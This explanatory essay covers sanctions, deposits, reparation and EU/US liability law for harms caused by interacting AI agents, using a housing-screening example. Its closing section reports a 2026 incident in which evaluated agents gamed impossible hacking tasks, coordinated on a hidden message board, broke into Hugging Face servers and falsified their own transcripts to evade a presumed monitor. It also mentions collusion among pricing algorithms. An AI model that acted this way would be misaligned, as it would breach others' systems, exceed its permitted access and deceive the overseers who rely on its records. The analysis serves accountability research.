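Agents and their owners can also be harmed by the system's own judgements, and the repair Buhnova calls for is mostly meant for them. When an authority must restrict an untrusted agent, she recommends adapting the restrictions to reduce the harm if the authority has misjudged it. She also describes "bad-mouthing" attacks, in which a group of agents gives a trustworthy agent bad recommendations to damage its reputation.

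Lifting the restriction is the easy part of the repair. The system also has to return any deposit it took and inform everyone who received the false score. Simply letting the agent earn its reputation back can be slow, as AgentCity's formula shows:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × latest score

Suppose λ is 0.9 and C has a reputation of 0.8. A faulty check gives C a score of 0 for a task it did properly, so its reputation falls to 0.72. If C then scores 0.8 on each of its next ten tasks, its reputation recovers only to about 0.77.

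This costs C's firm money, because AgentCity multiplies an agent's pay by a factor that rises from 0.75 at the lowest reputation to 1.25 at the highest. With a reputation of 0.72 instead of 0.8, C's pay for its next task is lower by 4% of the base pay, and the gap shrinks with each task after that. In total, the loss comes to 40% of the base pay for one task, or 400 euros if the base pay is 1,000. C may also lose work, since reputation affects which agent wins a contract.

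If the system has kept the individual scores, it can delete the false one and recalculate C's reputation. That restores the 0.8 at once, but C's firm should still receive compensation for what it lost in the meantime.

### Rules that contain their own remedy

A rule that only says "do not reject applicants because of their postcode" leaves open what should happen after a firm breaks it. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, provide a notation for rules that answer this in advance. They write A ⊗ B for "do A; failing that, owe B". The site might adopt the following rule for screening firms:

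do not reject her because of her postcode ⊗ offer her the flat within 48 hours ⊗ pay her loss within 30 days

A firm that obeys the first part of the rule owes nothing more. If it rejects her because of her postcode but then offers her the flat in time, it has repaired the violation. If it doesn't offer her the flat in time, it owes her the money, and if it doesn't pay, the violation remains unrepaired. A program can work through the chain in order, so nobody has to decide each time which remedy comes next.

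The order matters because a firm that pays has still violated the first duty rather than chosen another option, and the record can show the violation. The logic can also join separate rules. If the site's terms contain "A, failing that B" and an insurance policy makes C due when both A and B have failed, the combined rule is A ⊗ B ⊗ C.

But the logic rests on the assumption that B makes up for failing to do A. The rule "do not discriminate; failing that, owe ten euros" would be just as well formed, and a firm that paid the ten euros would have repaired its violation only in the formal sense. Any firm that gained more than ten euros by discriminating would probably treat the remedy as a price.

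### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose B's firm gains 1,000 euros by using the list of postcodes instead of checking applicants properly. Let p be the chance that the site sanctions the firm if it violates the norm, q the chance that the site sanctions it by mistake if it complies, and S the size of the sanction. The firm can expect:

- if it violates the norm: gain − p × S
- if it complies: −q × S

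Violating is the worse choice if gain − pS is less than −qS, which gives:

S > gain / (p − q)

With a gain of 1,000 euros, p = 0.25 and q = 0.05, the sanction must exceed 1,000/0.20 = 5,000 euros.

Wrongful sanctions make compliance less attractive. Ruan and Zhang require the profit from misconduct to be less than the chance of detection times the deposit times the share of the deposit that the owner forfeits. Their condition has no term for q. With the figures above, a sanction of 4,500 euros would satisfy it, since 0.25 × 4,500 = 1,125 is more than 1,000. But B's firm would expect to lose 125 euros by violating the norm and 225 euros by complying, so it would do better to violate it.

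If the site's method of finding culprits gets worse, the sanction has to grow quickly. With q at 0.20 instead of 0.05, the sanction must exceed 20,000 euros. If the site picks culprits at random, p equals q and no sanction deters anyone. Larger sanctions also cost honest firms more. At a sanction of 5,000 euros and q = 0.05, a complying firm already expects to lose 250 euros per decision, which may be enough to drive it off the site.

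The formula also requires that the site can collect the sanction. If B's firm has left a deposit of 2,000 euros and the site cannot reach its other assets, violating the norm is worth 1,000 − 0.25 × 2,000 = 500 euros and complying costs 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 euros. The firm is then 600 euros better off if it discriminates, however large the fine set in the rules. To deter it with this deposit, the site would need to raise p − q above 0.5, or check B's work often enough that the firm could gain no more than 400 euros between checks.

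The formula doesn't include the applicant's loss. A sanction of 5,000 euros might deter B's firm but would cover less than half of what she lost. If she had lost 200 euros, the same sanction would be 25 times her loss. A sensible rule would compensate her for the loss she can prove, whatever the size of the sanction, and put any excess into a common fund.

Compensation also deters, because the firm has to pay it. With the same p and q, if B's firm had to pay the whole 12,000 euros whenever the site found against it, the expected difference would be 0.20 × 12,000 = 2,400 euros, well above its gain. If it had to pay only its Shapley share of 2,000 euros, the difference would be 400 euros, and the site would have to add a penalty of more than 3,000 euros to outweigh the gain.

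All this describes a firm that weighs its expected gains and losses, but Reid and colleagues observe that an AI agent itself faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards. AgentCity therefore sanctions the human owner, who can correct or withdraw the agent. Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner willing to bear the financial loss can keep misbehaving until someone detects it.

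### Deposits, escrow and insurance

A deposit makes money available before anything goes wrong, which is useful when an operator might disappear. AgentCity requires one at registration. The main difficulty is setting its size. A deposit of 12,000 euros would cover the applicant's loss, but B applied the same postcodes to everybody. If B wrongly rejected 100 people who each lost as much, the claims would total 1.2 million euros. The deposit should therefore grow with the number of decisions still open to challenge. It should also stay locked until the time for complaints has passed, so that the firm cannot withdraw it and return under another name.

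In escrow, a third party holds the payment for a task until somebody has checked the work. AgentCity does this for every task. Escrow works well when an agent's customer receives bad work, because the loss is often close to the fee. It does little for the applicant. P's firm might pay B's firm 50 euros to screen her, and even if she received the whole fee, she would still be 11,950 euros short. She is also not a party to the contract, so the rules would have to give her a right to complain before the escrow released the money.

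Insurance can cover losses too large for one firm's deposit, but only if it has enough income. Ruan and Zhang estimate that under their default settings, AgentCity's treasury, which funds its insurance among other things, would take in 51,000 dollars a month and pay out 98,700. They expect changes to the settings to fix the shortfall.

Insurance can also weaken deterrence. If a policy covered both the compensation and the fines that B's firm owed, with no effect on later premiums, the firm would lose nothing by discriminating. The obvious solution is to insure the compensation but not the fines, and to let the insurer recover some of the compensation from a firm that was at fault.

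Zhu and colleagues think that smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, can encode payment conditions and dispute procedures, and that deposits and insurance can influence how agents behave in open markets. But a smart contract can release money by itself only when it can check the trigger, such as a missed deadline. Somebody has to look at the evidence to find out whether B discriminated.

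### Cancellation windows and arbitrators

Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree in advance on cancellation periods for high-value commitments, on who will arbitrate disputes and on what standard of evidence applies. In their example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars, then realises during the negotiation that it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cancellation period would have given the company time to withdraw before the seller shipped anything.

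The same device could have saved the applicant her flat. If the site had made P wait 48 hours after rejecting her before letting the flat to someone else, she could have asked for a review while restitution was still possible. At a rent of 1,200 euros a month, two empty days would cost the landlord about 80 euros, which seems small next to a loss of 12,000 euros. The delay would cost much more for agents that trade in seconds, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews work only at human speed.

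A window is of little use unless someone can decide the dispute. Reid and colleagues warn that recovery can stall when each principal claims that its agent acted correctly, as the firms behind P, B and C do. If the firms agree beforehand on an arbitrator and on the evidence, they avoid an argument about who should judge and know which records to keep.

### Reputation as a penalty

A site can also punish a firm by publishing its record. This needs no deposit, and the penalty can be large if the firm has a lot of future business to lose. In the earlier example, with a deposit of 2,000 euros, B's firm would have to face more than 3,000 euros in additional losses to be deterred, and losing a few customers might well cost it that much.

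The reputational penalty is weakest against a firm that plans to leave. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. They also warn that language models tend to overweight praise when summarising opinions about other agents, so a reputation system has to encourage negative reports. Reputation also depends on lasting identities, because an operator can otherwise abandon an identity that has a bad reputation.

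Damaging a firm's reputation doesn't compensate the applicant either, and it may make reparation harder, because a firm that loses all its customers may have no money left to pay her. This is a good reason to settle her claim before publishing the finding, or at least to secure the money first.

### Evidence from simulations

The largest test so far suggests that prevention can be more effective than penalties. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) simulates agents that learn by trial and error in two games. In one, they request parts of a limited resource and violate a norm by taking too much; in the other, they violate a norm by giving too little to a common pot. The system logs the agents' actions, checks for a drift towards violations and estimates which agents are responsible. It can then intervene by reducing an agent's reward or by installing a "policy patch",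 a small piece of software that suppresses forbidden actions.

Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations across nine methods and 324 combinations of settings. In 96% of the combinations, his system lowered the share of interactions that violated a norm compared with ordinary learning agents, with a median reduction of 11.9%. Total welfare hardly changed. When he planted malicious agents in runs of 2,000 steps, the system took a median of 71 steps to raise an alarm.

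These are relative reductions, and many violations remained. In the resource game with 50 agents, the share fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. A simple guard that blocked forbidden actions reduced the share to zero, but only because Alqithami designed the guard to make violations impossible.

He also tested the parts of the system separately, which is the most informative result for anyone designing sanctions.

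| Method (resource game, 50 agents) | Interactions that violated a norm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 75.4% |
| Detection only | 75.4% |
| Penalties only | 75.4% |
| Policy patches only | 62.7% |
| Full system | 62.6% |
| Full system without attribution | 75.4% |

The extra penalties made no difference, and nearly all of the effect came from the patches. Alqithami concludes that local penalties suffice to limit violations, and he proves a theorem to that effect under certain assumptions, including that the penalties exceed what an adversary can gain. His ablation test doesn't support that conclusion, but it does suggest that attribution matters, probably because the system needs to know which agents to patch.

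The result may not carry over to firms. The games already penalised violations for every method, so the test shows only that further penalties of this size added nothing. A firm that reads the rules and calculates its risks might respond differently from a program that learns slowly from its rewards. Patches are also harder to use between organisations, since B's firm would be unlikely to let a rival or a listings site rewrite B. The site could instead check each decision after B makes it and before it takes effect.

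With 500 agents, the system reduced violations by only 1.5% without malicious agents and 4.1% with them. In the resource game with 50 agents, it made the distribution of the resource somewhat less equal. None of the agents used a language model, and Alqithami used an ordinary log to simulate the tamper-evident ledger. No agent in the games received compensation, so the tests provide no evidence about reparation.

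Ruan and Zhang have preregistered their hypotheses for an AgentCity experiment with up to 1,000 agents, but have not yet chosen the main language model. They predict that sanctions will begin early and then become rarer as owners correct their agents. A program with fixed rules will stand in for the human adjudicators, so the results will not show how consistently people would judge cases.

### Settling the housing claim

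Suppose the site finds that P, B and C all contributed to the applicant's loss of 12,000 euros, and adopts the Shapley shares from the causal analysis. Under the simplest rule, each firm owes her only its own share. P's firm owes 8,000 euros and B's and C's firms owe 2,000 each, so she recovers the full loss if all three pay.

Under another rule, joint and several liability, she can claim the whole sum from any one of the firms. She might choose B's firm, which would pay her 12,000 euros and then recover 8,000 from P's firm and 2,000 from C's. If every firm can pay, each bears the same amount as before. The rules lead to different results only when a firm cannot pay, for example because P's firm has vanished.

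| Rule | P's firm bears | B's firm bears | C's firm bears | The applicant bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, everyone pays | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Own share only, P's firm gone | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Any one liable, P's firm gone, B's firm recovers only C's share | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Any one liable, P's firm gone, the others split its share | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

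If each firm owes only its own share, the applicant, who never chose to deal with P's firm, carries the risk that it disappears. B's and C's firms did choose to deal with it, and they could have checked who ran P or asked for a deposit before following its instructions. Making each firm liable for the whole amount gives them a reason to do so next time.

In the third row, B's firm bears five times as much as C's firm for the same conduct, only because the applicant happened to claim from it. Splitting the missing share equally between the two firms would remove this difference. A deposit would also reduce what both firms bear. If P's firm had left 5,000 euros with the site, the missing amount would fall from 8,000 euros to 3,000, and B's and C's firms would bear 3,500 each after splitting it.

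A firm could also be fully liable when its messaging agent only passed on the list of postcodes, if that firm were the only participant with money. The site should therefore limit full liability to firms whose agents breached a duty. But if the site's norm binds only screening agents, this limit also excludes P's firm, and B's and C's firms owe 6,000 euros each from the start. Those two firms would have good reason to demand a norm against instructing others to discriminate.

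Full liability with a split of missing shares seems the better default for a site that admits firms it cannot easily trace. The settlement should require the firms to pay compensation, delete the false reason for her rejection wherever B has sent it, and stop using the postcodes.

### Collusion, false complaints and appeals

Firms that profit together from a violation have no reason to report one another. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit communication channel. Such collusion is hard to prove afterwards, so p is low. If p − q were only 0.02, a gain of 1,000 euros would require a sanction of more than 50,000 euros. Reid and colleagues would rather have the marketplace watch for matching price movements and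 suspend the agents involved. This stops the harm sooner, but customers who overpaid still need refunds.

To detect collusion in votes, AgentCity has its agents rank all the proposals, and software flags pairs of agents whose rankings are unusually similar. The planned test uses five agents instructed to submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest case to detect. Smaller groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection. Two honest agents built on the same language model might also produce similar rankings, so a flag should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

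The people who judge disputes can collude too. AgentCity's panel has at least five members, excludes anyone linked to a participating agent, and can take a corrupt member's deposit by a two-thirds vote. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67% to 80% of the value at stake, and call this economically irrational. By this figure alone, though, bribery would still be profitable for anyone who stood to gain more than the bribe, such as someone who could take the whole value.

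Who receives the fines affects who is tempted to lie. If complainants received the whole fine, a rival could earn thousands of euros from a false report about C. AgentCity avoids this by paying fines into a common treasury, but the treasury also funds governance rewards, so those who run the system could benefit from more fines. Both problems would be reduced if complainants received only their proven loss and none of the excess went to anyone who decides cases.

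A site could also require complainants to leave a deposit, which they would forfeit if they knowingly lied. The formula for sanctions also sets the minimum deposit. If a rival gains 1,000 euros from C's suspension, and the site would catch half of all lies but wrongly condemn 5% of honest complaints, the deposit must exceed 1,000/(0.50 − 0.05), or about 2,222 euros. The applicant may not have that much, so the site could exempt people who can prove that an agent rejected them. For firms that complain about one another, it could use their existing deposits. Nobody should lose a deposit merely because a complaint fails, since a true complaint can fail for lack of records.

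Appeals protect honest firms and can lower the sanction needed to deter violations. Suppose an appeal overturns 80% of wrongful sanctions and 10% of deserved ones. In the original example, the probability of a wrongful sanction (q) falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and that of a deserved one (p) from 0.25 to 0.225, so the sanction must exceed only 1,000/0.215, or about 4,651 euros. An honest firm's expected loss falls from 250 euros to about 47. But an appeal that overturned half of all sanctions, whether deserved or not, would double the required sanction to 10,000 euros.

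Somebody also has to go without the money during an appeal. If the site holds it until the appeal ends, the applicant may have to pay for temporary housing herself. If the site pays her at once and B's firm wins, the firm may never get the money back. A common fund could advance her part of the sum and recover it from whoever loses, if the site can still find them.

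## How courts obtain evidence and order compensation

A court can force a firm to open its records and can take money from the firm's bank account. A listings site can do neither, although it can forfeit a deposit and suspend an agent. A court can also presume a fact that the claimant cannot prove, leaving the other side to disprove it.

These powers matter most when a firm never agreed to a site's rules or deposited too little. If B's firm has 2,000 euros on deposit and the applicant wins a judgment for 12,000, the court's officers can seize the other 10,000 from the firm's accounts. EU law also lets a creditor freeze a debtor's bank account in most other member states before judgment, so the debtor cannot empty it first. None of this helps if the firm has no assets or nobody knows who runs the agent.

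How much help a claimant gets also depends on the kind of harm. European law will soon be fairly generous to people whose bodies or belongings are damaged by software, but it does much less for people who lose money in other ways.

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

A court can order a firm to hand over a log only if the log exists. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) addresses this problem. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it.

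Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs they control.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified it. Article 12 does not require any firm to sign its entries, anchor them with an outsider or record which other agent gave an instruction. B's firm might therefore comply with a log that includes every rejection but omits P's message. The Act also gives a rejected person no right to the log itself, although Article 86 entitles people affected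 by certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the decision.

Providers must also report serious incidents to a national authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule helps in a case like the applicant's, because if B's firm changed B the next day, nobody could rerun her application with a different postcode.

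Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a law firm's summary, notes that serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a high-risk screening agent could qualify. The authority that receives the incident report must then inform the public bodies that protect those rights, and they can request documents that an applicant might never obtain herself.

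Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those on logs. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The rule on reporting incidents is outside the postponed chapter and formally applies already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in that chapter, so there is probably little to report before December 2027.

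Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If B's firm launched B in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, B could remain exempt for years. Annex III includes the scoring of people's creditworthiness but does not name private tenant screening, so B may not be covered at all. An agent that rates applicants' finances might be covered, but one that only filters postcodes probably would not be.

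### Claims for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, since a correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

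The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

Suppose the applicant finds another flat, where one firm's agent runs the heating and another firm's agent buys the electricity. On a freezing night, the buying agent sends the heating agent a request to reduce consumption because prices have peaked, and the heating agent turns the heating off completely. The pipes burst and ruin 12,000 euros' worth of her furniture.

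She has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The maker of the heating agent therefore cannot dismiss the other agent's message as someone else's responsibility if it could foresee that the two agents would be connected.

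The European Union adds in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This largely answers Matthias's argument that makers of learning machines cannot fairly be liable for what they could not predict. Manufacturers still have one defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, and member states may remove the defence for some products.

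If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence at their disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendants to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as a large volume of raw logs.

Several presumptions then make her case easier to prove:

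- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Lacking the means to log that the law requires counts as breaking such a rule.
- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

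The defendants can rebut each presumption. But the claimant doesn't have to explain how the agents work internally, which helps considerably when a language model made the decision.

The records she needs may be deleted before she sues. She has three years to bring a claim, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible, but the AI Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months. A firm cannot disclose a log it has lawfully deleted, and the presumption about logging applies to products that lack the means to keep a log. She might still argue that proving her case is excessively difficult, but a court would have to agree. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so she may struggle to get records from a company that only hosts the agents' language model.

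If both agents were defective, their manufacturers are jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays her can recover part of the money from the other under national law. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to her, and no contract can exclude that liability.

The directive also makes it easier to find someone to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can seek compensation from the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the claimant cannot identify any liable firm within the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. The same applies to some online platforms, mainly those that present the product as if it were their own.

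### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage), privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore doesn't cover the 12,000 euros that the applicant lost because B and C rejected her, though it would cover the same amount in ruined furniture. Companies cannot claim at all (Bloomberg Law, *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*).

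| Harm caused by agents | Covered by the product directive? | Other law that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot breaks someone's leg | Yes | National negligence law |
| An agent deletes somebody's family photos | Yes, for the resulting material loss | Contract law |
| Screening agents refuse a flat because of ethnicity | No | Equality law |
| An agent leaks an applicant's bank statements | No | Data protection law |
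| Pricing agents collude and customers overpay | No | Competition law |
| An agent wrongly labels a trader a fraud and sales fall | No | National law on contract, defamation or negligence |

Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation provides a right to compensation, and Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) lists it as a separate basis for claims. It covers distress as well as financial loss, and firms involved in the same unlawful processing can each be liable for all the damage.

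The main EU law on discrimination is the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers housing offered to the public. It prohibits neutral-looking rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rules are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none.

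Its weakness is that claimants may struggle to get evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or why. A national court could, however, consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The rejected applicant can therefore only hope that the court will count the firms' refusal against them, whereas the owner of the ruined furniture gets a disclosure order.

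The proposed AI Liability Directive would have narrowed this difference. According to a question-and-answer page on EUbusiness, it would have covered claims against anyone whose fault influenced an AI system, for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists the directive's main tools as lower requirements of proof, court powers to request evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

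The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In February 2025, it announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American criticism may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page dates the official withdrawal to October 2025.

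The withdrawal hurts some victims more than others. Victims of discrimination can still rely on the shifted burden of proof, but the trader wrongly labelled a fraud has no comparable EU-wide rule and depends on the evidence and presumptions that national courts allow.

### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

Courts dealt with unidentifiable causes of harm long before software agents existed. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third while aiming at quail, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each hunter was only 50% likely to have fired it, so under the usual standard of "more likely than not" the injured man would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the full damages.

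The applicant doesn't need this rule for her rejection, because the records show that B and C both rejected her and that either rejection was enough. She would need it if only one agent had harmed her and she couldn't show which. For example, suppose B's and C's firms both store her bank statements without a password, and one copy appears on a public website. If no record shows where the copy came from, she is in the same position as the injured hunter.

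The argument for shifting the burden of proof to defendants is stronger here than it was in the 1948 hunting case. The hunters had no way to trace the pellet, but a firm can keep a sealed record of every access to a file and use it to clear itself. The rule would therefore give firms a reason to keep good records.

Shifting the burden also has limits. In *Summers*, both possible culprits were before the court and both had been careless. If B's firm had protected the file properly, shifting the burden would punish a compliant firm for a gap in its log. If fifty careless firms held the file, each would have roughly a 2% chance of being the source, which is a weak reason to make one of them pay the full compensation.

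In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell had developed a tumour years after her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify the one that had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court held that if she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would be liable in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. In 1988, the court confirmed that each company owes no more than its own share. If the defendants hold 70% of the market, a claimant with a loss of 12,000 euros therefore recovers only 8,400 euros. In 1992, the Dutch Supreme Court instead allowed DES claimants to claim their full loss from any of the manufacturers.

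Market share worked for DES because the companies made it to the same formula, so a company with twice the sales created roughly twice the risk. Agents vary much more. Suppose three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants' files, and their yearly chances of leaking a given file are 1%, 1% and 6%. Multiplying each firm's share by its chance of a leak gives 0.5, 0.3 and 1.2, so the firms create 25%, 15% and 60% of the risk. The third firm would pay 2,400 of the 12,000 euros under a market-share rule, but 7,200 if payments were based on risk.

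Where someone has measured the risks, dividing compensation by each firm's share of the risk would be fairer than dividing it by market share. Market share mainly suits cases where many firms run the same defective agent in much the same way.

*Sindell* also gives firms a reason to destroy evidence if they control whether they can be identified. The third firm would owe the full 12,000 euros if a court could tell from its log that it was the source, but only 2,400 if nobody could tell. It would save 9,600 euros by deleting the log. Courts should therefore apply proportional shares only to firms that kept proper records, and put the heavier burden of *Summers* on careless firms that did not.

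### The defence that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system autonomously caused the harm, a defence that a firm could otherwise raise even if it accepted all the facts. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which contains the rule, applies to defendants that developed, modified or used the AI system.

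Baker Botts, an American law firm, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence and creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove the rest of her case. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and the comparative fault of others.

In a Californian version of the housing case, B's firm could not plead that B had decided by itself to use postcodes. The firm could still plead that C would have rejected the applicant anyway, that the firm could not have foreseen the effect of the list, or that P's firm was more at fault. The last defence is the most useful when several firms' agents act together. The foreseeability defence also revives much of the argument for a responsibility gap.

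### The applicant's claim

Suppose B and C reject the applicant in an EU country in October 2026. Her best claim is for discrimination. The AI Act's duties on logs do not yet apply, and neither does the new product directive, which would not cover her loss anyway.

Data protection law entitles her to see the data the firms hold about her, so she can begin by asking for it. If the decision was fully automated and had significant effects, the firms must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved. A court may well presume discrimination if she can then show that she met every other condition and that applicants from the listed postcodes, who mostly belong to one ethnic group, are regularly rejected. B's and C's firms would then have to disprove discrimination or justify the rule.

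P's firm is in a worse position under the law than under the site's norms, which bound only screening agents. The Racial Equality Directive treats an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. P's firm could reply that its instruction mentioned postcodes, not ethnicity, and a court would have to decide whether it still counts as an instruction to discriminate. The directive still gives her an argument against the firm that started the scheme.

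The firms behind B and C would also argue that neither rejection made a difference. Many legal systems make an exception to the but-for test when each of several acts was sufficient to cause the harm, often using a version of the NESS test. National law determines the size of the award and whether she can collect all of it from one firm.

In the United States, a screening company can face such a claim even when a landlord makes the final decision. Tenants with housing vouchers alleged in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* that SafeRent's scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to limit its use of the scores for voucher holders. The court therefore never ruled on whether it was liable.

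### Strict liability or fault

The applicant's claim would be simpler under strict liability, which would require the firms to pay whenever their agents wrongly caused someone to lose a flat, even if no one had been careless. Under fault liability, she must also show that a firm failed to take reasonable care.

Under strict liability, she does not have to argue about the standard of care for software agents, which is largely unsettled and on which the firms hold nearly all the evidence. Strict liability also makes firms take into account harm that care does not prevent. Suppose the joint screening process causes expected losses of 60,000 euros a year, and B's firm could reduce them to 24,000 by spending 20,000 on tests. Under a fault rule, a firm that runs the tests owes nothing for the remaining 24,000, so it has no financial reason to consider screening fewer people or leaving more decisions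 to staff. The European Union calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern production.

Strict liability is rarely as simple as it sounds. Under the product directive, a claimant would still have to show a defect. That depends on how safe people are entitled to expect the program to be, which can come close to asking whether its maker was careful. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers, so a landlord who sets up a sound agent badly may not be liable under it, whereas a fault rule covers anyone who was careless.

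Fault liability has a further advantage when several firms contribute to the same harm. The tests are worth running, since they cost 20,000 euros and prevent 36,000 in losses. But suppose B's and C's firms are strictly liable and always split the compensation equally. B's firm then pays 30,000 without the tests and 32,000 with them (12,000 in compensation and 20,000 for the tests). It saves money by not testing, because half the benefit of the tests goes to C's firm. Under a fault rule that requires the tests, B's firm would run them, because it pays 20,000 if it complies and at least 30,000 if it does not.

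This is a good argument against equal shares, but a weaker one against strict liability towards the victim. The firms could owe the applicant her full loss regardless of fault, and then divide it among themselves according to who had been careless. If B's firm ran the tests and C's firm did nothing, C's firm would reimburse whatever B's firm had paid her. B's firm would again pay 20,000 euros with the tests and at least 30,000 without them. Courts would still have to decide who was careless, but they would do so after the applicant had been paid, in a dispute between two firms with logs and lawyers. B's firm would still bear the whole loss if C's firm went bankrupt, which is the usual risk of joint and several liability.

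## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack tests many of the methods described so far because hundreds of agents took part, some of them falsified their own records, and Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation. It is easier than the housing case in one important way, because all the agents had the same principal, OpenAI, which publicly acknowledged them as its own ten days after the break-in began.

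The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret code, called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the specified way, which they did not intend. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store inside OpenAI's systems and reach the internet through it.

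*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of a group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

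### Records that the agents could falsify

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, they found clear evidence of falsification, where the record shows one command but the agent had run another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. The true share is probably higher, since their automated search missed some cases, including falsification by the agent that had started the message board, and skilful falsification would be the hardest kind to find.

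Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But they believed that a program would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining the flag improperly, and they were trying to defeat that check. OpenAI ran no such program, so they could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags.

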